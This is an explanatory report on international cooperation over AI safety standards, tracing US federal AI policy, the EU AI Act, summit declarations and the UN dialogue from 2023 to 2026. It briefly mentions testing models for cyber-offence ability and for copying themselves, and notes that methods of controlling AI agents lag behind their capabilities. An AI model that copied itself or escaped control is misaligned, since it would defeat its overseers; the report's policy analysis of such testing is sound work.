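# International cooperation on AI safety standards under changing national AI policies, and the claim of an AI arms race

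## Background: how countries share safety standards, and what an arms race is

International cooperation on AI safety standards is the effort by governments, standards bodies and companies in different countries to agree on how to build, test and report on advanced AI. It took shape in 2023, when governments began setting up public bodies to test frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at a given time. The national policies behind it have shifted since January 2025. The United States has put competitiveness and security first, the European Union has delayed parts of its AI law, and China has promoted institutions of its own. People disagree about whether these changes contribute to an AI arms race, partly because the words "standard" and "race" are used loosely.

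### Four kinds of standard

An AI safety standard is an agreed, documented way to build, test or report on an AI system so that people can understand and limit its risks. Four kinds of document fit this definition, and they differ in who writes them and what happens to someone who ignores them.

The two most important international bodies that write technical standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on AI in which national standards bodies take part. In a specification on testing AI systems, ISO (2025) explains how to apply an older series of software-testing standards to AI. Nobody has to follow the specification unless a law or contract requires it.

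Safety rules set by law are mandatory. For example, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment, such as the safety promises sixteen AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, risks only its reputation.

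Evaluators can also share a testing practice by agreeing to work in the same way. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on how to choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), write the prompts and check the grading. The advice comes from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

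In the EU, a voluntary standard can gain legal weight. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft a standard, checks the result against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that complies with a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that it meets the law's requirements unless they can prove otherwise. The standard is still voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance with the law some other way.

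### One requirement, from research to law

Take the requirement that a developer test whether its model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Researchers supplied the testing methods, including capture-the-flag tests and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag test, the evaluator hides a "flag" in a vulnerable computer system and gives the model a limited number of messages in which to break in and find it. A program can then score the attempt as a pass or a fail. A cyber range is a synthetic network in which the model may have to move from machine to machine and evade defences. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes both methods and their weaknesses. Challenges from capture-the-flag competitions are smaller and simpler than real software, so they are most useful for ruling out a capability. A model that fails challenges which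 human experts solve quickly is unlikely to find real flaws that take experts much longer, but passing is weaker evidence that it can find them. The score also depends on elicitation, the work an evaluator puts into prompts, tools and supporting software to get the model's best performance. Two laboratories that put in different amounts of work can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

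Estimating harm from a score requires more assumptions. In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's operation time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the added risk is 25% of the harm that such attacks already cause. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this linear, because each extra target may be harder to break into and cheaper attacks may attract new attackers.

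The same document is also the national guideline. The American institute, part of the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued it in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment, with an appendix on cyber misuse. Companies can choose whether to follow it, which is typical of guidance from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI and develop methods for testing it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with no regulatory powers, built around evaluations. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 it released another voluntary draft, on automated tests of language models, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated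 Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it.

The International Network based its 2026 document largely on that CAISI draft. Its members list cyber misuse as one possible reason to run an evaluation, but they exclude red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. The Network says many of the same practices apply to agents. Still, capture-the-flag tests are mostly agent tests, and the members' written agreement covers the easier part of the work.

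ISO and IEC move more slowly and have a wider membership. ISO registered a project on red teaming AI systems in April 2025. Another project, on assessing AI systems that generate text, had reached a working-group draft by mid-2026, according to ISO. Both cover general testing methods rather than cyberattacks specifically. Singapore proposed the text-generation standard, and SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, including some from the United States and China, were expected at the committee's meeting there. Research can also feed directly into these standards. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports that an ISO/IEC standard on verifying AI systems cites its work as an example of standardised testing.

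Article 55 requires providers to test their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The article does not mention cyberattacks, but the code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission does. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It asks for evaluations that are accurate in the test setting, that hold outside it and that others can reproduce, and it requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least as much skill as a plausible attacker would. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

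The steps of method, guideline, standard and law happened out of order. The duty in Article 55 applied from 2 August 2025, when the ISO project on red teaming was a few months old. European standards bodies had not produced a standard for frontier models either. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021, but the standards it is now drafting for the AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the law. The code of practice is used in place of a frontier-model standard until one exists.

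International standards do not automatically become part of European law. JTC 21 may adopt ISO texts whole, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on them. But the Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, did not match the AI Act's requirements for quality management, and it ordered a new standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted one in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). Standards can also draw on national codes. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers protecting AI systems from attack, rather than testing whether they help attackers. It is meant to feed into a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

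### Why countries want the same tests

A model trained in one country is soon on sale, or free to download, in many others, so its risks can cross borders too. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England acknowledged this in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which calls many of the risks "inherently international in nature".

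Testing is also expensive because it takes computing power and expert time, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that some of the expertise, such as on chemical and biological weapons, is scarce and closely guarded. If ten governments each build their own test of the same model, they pay ten times for roughly the same answer, and the developer has to deal with ten sets of testers. For this reason, signatories of the EU's code acknowledge the advantage of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure.

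A country's safety also depends on other countries' rules. Even if it requires its own developers to test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, criminals can attack its hospitals with a model from a country that has no such requirement. The laxer the rules elsewhere, the less a strict rule at home improves safety, and domestic firms may also lose business because of it.

A single world standard is not obviously desirable, because if everyone uses one test, everyone shares its blind spots. The Bletchley Declaration allowed for approaches that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left each government free to decide how much to harmonise.

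### Two kinds of data

Arguments about data crossing borders often confuse two things that have little in common. One is personal data, which is information about identifiable people. Developers use it when they train models on text and images that contain it, and when they store what users type into a service. Privacy law determines whether it may leave a country.

Testers and regulators need safety information from one another. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) includes a statement of intent from the leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024, which lists much of this information: models' capabilities, limitations and risks, the monitoring of harms and incidents, and the exchange of evaluations and data sets. Trade secrets, security and the risk of leaked tests usually hinder sharing more than privacy does. Developers worry about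 trade secrets, so the EU AI Act requires regulators to keep the information they collect confidential. Governments worry that a detailed account of how a model helped someone break into a network would teach others to do the same. Evaluators risk a leak each time they share a test set, and a model that has seen the questions in training will score too high.

Personal data and safety information overlap. A report of an AI incident may include a user's conversations, in which case privacy law applies to the report. But a government can loosen restrictions on sharing personal data while tightening those on sharing test results, or do the reverse.

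### Arms races and what resembles them

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Camp and Bachman (2025) describe concern about an AI "arms race" in which governments and industry "cut corners and eschew safety research and regulation". The quoted words come from a 2023 article in the *Harvard International Review*. Many people use "arms race" in this sense, which combines states arming against each other with the weakening of safety rules, though either can happen without the other.

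An arms race, in the stricter sense, is a build-up in which each rival expands its capability because the other does. Two states that both spend more on AI are not in an arms race if each would have spent the same regardless of the other. A sign of an arms race is that one government expands a programme, the other expands its own and cites that as the reason, and the first then responds in turn.

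A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. It can produce an arms race that neither side wanted. For example, one state might stop selling advanced chips abroad to keep them out of foreign weapons, and another might see this as an attempt to hold back its whole economy and retaliate. Credible proof of defensive intent should ease a security dilemma, but it would achieve little against a rival that simply wants to dominate.

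In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions or firms lower safety requirements because they fear losing business or position to those that demand less. This can happen even between close allies that don't fear each other militarily. The sign of such a race is that a government drops or delays a safety requirement and cites a competing jurisdiction's laxer rules as the reason.

Ordinary commercial competition, in which firms try to win customers with better or cheaper products, can move as fast as an arms race. It is recognizable because firms compete regardless of which country they are in. When an American company rushes to release a model in response to another American company, the rush can be explained without any rivalry between states.

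All of these signs depend to some extent on the reasons people give, which may be self-serving. Officials who want a larger budget and companies that want lighter rules both gain from race framing, the description of AI development as a contest between states that one of them must win. A government's actions when its rival slows down are better evidence of an arms race than its statements when the rival speeds up.

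The claim that recent policy changes fuel an arms race can now be put as a chain of four steps:

1. One state changes its AI policy.
2. Another state perceives the change as a threat.
3. Each speeds up its AI development in response to the other.
4. Safety falls as a result.

Any of these steps may fail to happen. A foreign government may ignore or even welcome deregulation (the removal, delay or refusal of binding duties on companies). Both states may speed up development independently, because the technology has improved or investors have money to spend. Faster development lowers safety only if testing, standards or the exchange of safety information suffer, which observers have to check separately. The trigger may also be something other than a policy. For example, Camp and Bachman say that DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, heightened the talk of a race.

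### The position at the end of 2024

The summits of 2023 and 2024 produced the texts that later changes can be measured against. At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration (UK government, 2023). They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and committed to building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and developing tests and policies in their own countries. The declaration created no legal duties and set no standards. The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and some companies, but not China, went further by supporting the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement on collaboration between governments and AI developers.

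The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and the statement of intent on safety science on 21 May 2024. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a broader statement of their plan to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, such as meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. China signed neither text, but according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the discussions on safety.

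AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the companies' pledge, lists sixteen developers that signed, including China's Zhipu.ai as well as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, a company that could not bring the risk back down would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies were to set these thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and the text provided no penalty for breaking the pledge.

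In November 2024 ten governments founded the International Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to put the Seoul statement of intent into practice. China was not a member. The Bletchley Declaration was the only summit declaration up to that point that both the United States and China had supported.

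## United States federal AI policy from January 2025 to December 2026

At the end of 2024, the main federal duty on companies building frontier models was to report to the government. President Biden had created this duty by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can withdraw with a signature. President Trump withdrew it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His administration then opposed new general duties on AI developers, but in 2026 it began asking to see their most capable models before release.

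### The reporting duties that lapsed

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2, which the Federal Register (2023) prints in full, invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a very large general-purpose model or intended to. The reports had to cover:

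- the company's current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run it, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

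NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence events, or copy itself. The section did not require companies to pass a test or to hold back a model that did badly.

Few companies were large enough for the duties to apply. The initial threshold for a model was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For a cluster, it was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and linked by fast connections. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would take 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

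Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to tell the department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In September 2024 the department proposed a separate rule under which developers and cluster owners would file their reports quarterly, covering their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

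Trump revoked the order, along with many others, in Executive Order 14148. This ended the president's instruction to collect the reports, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under the order. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to review every action taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies that could not finish this immediately had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. The new policy was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for it.

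### A new name and a new plan

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of the tasks listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* would have suited the old institute. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models for hidden flaws and foreign influence. The last task listed was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

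Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Chris MacKenzie) describes the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. CAISI's later work supports MacKenzie's view on testing. Carvao's case is stronger on international work, because an agency ordered to secure American dominance of standards attends standards meetings partly as a competitor.

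The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with the removal of "red tape". Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and NIST was to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary AI risk management framework. The plan also recommends safety research on why models behave as they do and how to control them, and it gives CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, in partnership with their developers.

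The AI Action Plan criticizes AI governance efforts by the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and the body that manages internet names. It says too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'", or have been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It proposes that the United States stay in these bodies and that American diplomats use their position there to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* explains that China may fill the gap if the United States does not take part.

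Elsewhere, the plan proposes that American companies export hardware, models, software and standards together to countries that join "America's AI alliance". It also says that allies should adopt American export controls, and that Washington should consider tariffs and other penalties for allies that supply what the United States withholds. These proposals still involve international cooperation, but its purpose is to exclude some countries. The plan prefers to arrange this cooperation among smaller groups of countries rather than rely only on multilateral treaty bodies.

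### The effort to override state laws

The July plan called for steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but allowed that states could pass "prudent laws". In December Trump went further, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and an end to state laws that conflict with it in an order published by the Federal Register (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy".

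A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through courts, money and federal agencies. The Attorney General was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous ones, and states with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace state rules. Trump also asked for a draft law that would displace state AI laws more broadly, while sparing those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

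According to the law firm Pillsbury, by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Members of both parties in Congress had also released a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The dispute matters abroad because, without a federal reporting duty, the states are the most likely source of binding American rules on disclosure. The December order specifically targets state laws that require developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution.

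### Access before release

The administration changed its policy on frontier testing in the spring of 2026. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, adding to 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which a legal analysis on Mondaq attributes to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

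The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, helps develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners may receive the model before the public does. An earlier outline allowed 90 days of government access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

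Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Compared with the duties that lapsed in 2025, the arrangement looks like this:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of training computation | Those above a threshold of cyber capability |
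| What the government gets | Reports on training, weights, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-copying | Cyberattacks |
| Large computing clusters | Owners report location and capacity | No provision |

The newer order is stronger in some ways, because testers learn more from a model than from its developer's account of it, and a capability threshold can catch a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Tanner and colleagues add that the order does not explain what evaluators should do with their access beyond deciding whether a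 model is covered, and that it gives NIST only a consultative role. They could not tell whether the new framework would be connected to CAISI's testing or separate from it.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replacing a Biden-era one. It directs agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, from several suppliers, and to make sure the models are reliable and controllable. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though an agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The civil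 liberties group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

### Mixed signals in the autumn

Trump's public statements that autumn are harder to reconcile with one another than his orders are. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November in Shenzhen, where he also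 met President Xi Jinping, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

These remarks did not change any company's legal duties, but they leave foreign negotiators unsure what Washington would accept. The condition about China in the November remark, however, fits the written policy since January 2025, under which safeguards are tolerable if they do not cause the United States to lose its lead.

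Congress may matter more to AI policy from 2027, because Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

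### Whether this was deregulation

Much of federal AI policy in this period was deregulatory. Trump withdrew the reporting requirements and directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. He also disclaimed any licensing power in the same order that sought access to AI models.

The administration's security measures added restrictions. It tightened chip rules and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that want to sell AI to the military or intelligence agencies must now accept contract terms that limit their control over their own products. The July plan is also stricter than Biden's order on one point of biosecurity. Biden's order sought to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and suggested that a supplier's own statement could serve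 as proof. The plan keeps the requirement but recommends enforcing it instead of relying on voluntary statements.

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent overall shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. This fits the record better than "deregulation" alone, and it helps explain why Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) presents the June order as a move towards oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in form" and stresses the machinery behind it. Developers deciding whether to cooperate know that the government buys their products and has already made one company suspend a model.

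The federal government reduced the duties that applied to every large developer on known terms, and gained more power over particular companies, customers and models. Other countries can copy a published rule with a numerical threshold, but they can do much less with a contract clause or a classified benchmark.

### The administration's reasons and the critics' reply

The administration's economic argument is that legislators are writing rules before anyone knows which risks are real, and that this hurts start-ups most, because complying with fifty sets of state rules may put a company without a large legal department out of business. In its July plan, the administration also argues that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption in fields such as health care, and that unclear and complex regulation slows adoption further.

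The plan's security rationale is that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in American models, because American companies lead, so testing those models gives the country a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. If the United States slowed down, those capabilities might instead appear first in a country that would not warn others. A voluntary scheme can also start within weeks, whereas Congress has yet to pass a general AI safety law.

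The distrust of global regulators also has a basis. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The burden of a global rule on frontier development would therefore fall mostly on American companies, and little of it on most of the countries voting for the rule. Washington also has reason to ask who would draft such a rule, because Chinese companies have worked on surveillance standards.

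In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Kenton Thibaut welcomes the aim of countering China in international bodies but doubts that the United States can do it while cutting the State Department staff who know those bodies. Thibaut also observes that the July plan treats partners mainly as customers or obstacles. In the same collection, Trisha Ray argues that the United States has long benefited from setting the agenda, which includes the power to keep a proposal from being considered. A government gives up that advantage if it stays away or attends only to object.

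The economic argument is weak against Executive Order 14110. Its reporting duties applied only at a scale of computation far beyond most start-ups, and developers had to file paperwork but did not need permission to train or release a model. The only objection in the July plan is that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The argument is stronger against a patchwork of state laws, where the compliance costs are easier to see.

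The security argument depends on whether the companies with the most dangerous models take part in the preview. If they do, the government may learn more than it did from written reports. If one stays out, officials have no general right to the information they could have demanded in 2024.

### How domestic policy reaches international cooperation

A change in American policy can affect other countries' safety work even when no foreign government is a party to it. The most visible effect is on what American negotiators may sign. The administration was willing to sign a statement with dozens of governments when it matched policy at home. In June 2026, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten days later the United Nations opened its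 first global dialogue on AI governance. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. According to Tanner and colleagues, the European Union's speaker there warned of a race to the bottom.

Cooperation also depends on whether both sides impose comparable legal duties. When the evaluation and incident-reporting duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2025, the nearest American equivalent had been revoked six months earlier. American companies that sell in Europe must still comply with the Act, so much of the testing may happen anyway, but no American agency has a general right to the results. Under the 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department would have held red-team results based on NIST's guidance, and European regulators could have tried to agree on a common format with it. The American government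 can now share only what companies choose to provide, on terms that protect their secrets.

The US record on testing capacity is better than CAISI's change of name suggested. CAISI expanded its agreements with frontier developers from two to five, and the International Network still draws on its work, but the United States was absent from one of the Network's joint tests. Secrecy may be the more serious problem for partners. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and NSPM-11 calls for standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only "where appropriate". Close intelligence allies may see some of this work, but most Network members will not, so their evaluators will be unable to compare their results with the classified tests.

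Rivals also draw conclusions from US policy. Three days after the July plan came out, China presented its own global AI governance plan and promoted a new international organisation for AI. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* suggests that Beijing was more assertive "likely because" it sensed a void to fill in the "America First" era. This is an inference by outside analysts, who also note that China has long promoted its technology through multilateral bodies. Three days is also too short a time to write such a plan in reply. If the analysts are right, China saw the American retreat from global rules as an opportunity rather than the threat that an arms race would require. They attribute China's hostile language to other parts of US policy, namely export controls and talk of dominance.

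## Summit declarations, the United Nations dialogue and China's new organisation

After Trump returned to office, governments negotiated declarations in Paris and New Delhi, the United Nations (UN) opened a forum for all its members, and China founded its own organisation. The New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "safety", was the first summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed.

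### Paris, February 2025

France held its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks into Trump's term. The declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The countries include China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Canada and Germany, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia or Israel. The total may have grown afterwards, since HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64.

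The signatories set six priorities, one of which listed safety among seven qualities, calling for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but added none of their own on frontier models. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", and they did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons.

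Some of the signatories' promises can be checked, though none involves testing a model. A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and the summit welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. The signatories also reaffirmed a promise in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The UN has since set up both.

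Neither the United States nor Britain immediately explained its refusal to sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Agence Europe reported that the British government then cited the "national interest". A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

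The American objection seems to have been different. The US government gave no formal reason that day, but Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Trump had ordered a new AI policy 19 days earlier, and the resulting plan was still five months away. The two refusals are therefore weak evidence that the two countries were retreating from safety together.

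### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later, India's AI Impact Summit produced a declaration that nearly every major power endorsed. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture as endorsers. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Late additions brought the total to 91, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026).

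The declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", but the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text. Where the Bletchley signatories had written of serious harm, the governments in New Delhi agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation.

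In most of the declaration, governments take note of voluntary projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI and a playbook on training workers. The project closest to a safety standard is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. Anyone can check whether it exists and what it contains, but no government promised to fund it, add to it or use it.

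Companies made separate voluntary pledges at the summit, including one to share evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The United States could endorse this declaration without changing its position, because the text set no binding rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

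The declaration's defenders can fairly reply that the summit was about a different problem. Many countries that endorsed the declaration have little computing power and few trained specialists, and they may see a dangerous model in California or Hangzhou as a more distant threat than having no say in the technology. India also got the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel to endorse one document on AI, which no previous host of an AI summit had managed.

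### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the two bodies promised in the Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society to discuss how to govern AI.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They presented a preliminary report in July 2026, covering subjects from the state of the science to human rights and child safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel argues that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

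Because the panel reports only once a year, it will struggle to keep up with AI development. It estimated that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, and said that reliable methods of control are lagging behind. At that rate, capacity would grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in twelve months. The panel will publish shorter briefs between its annual reports, but the planned subjects are the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

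The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the panel's work. This gives rival governments less to object to, but it leaves the hard task of making recommendations to the Dialogue, which has less time than the panel.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI in which all 193 UN member states met with the private sector, civil society and researchers. The organisers had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with areas such as infrastructure, skills and public administration. Most other groups ranked safety first.

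This is probably because safety rules would mostly bind companies in a few countries, while most governments face a shortage of computers and engineers themselves. The ranking came from written submissions rather than a vote, so it is a rough guide. Still, it helps explain the New Delhi text, because a declaration that must please most governments will tend to put access first.

However, building a country's AI capacity can also support safety. The panel counts the ability to govern AI as part of the divide between countries, and a state with no one who can evaluate a model can contribute little to a shared test. Funding evaluators would therefore serve both aims, while funding data centres might increase only capacity.

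The United States sent only working-level officials. Experts at a Brookings discussion later that month, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. Some called Geneva the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

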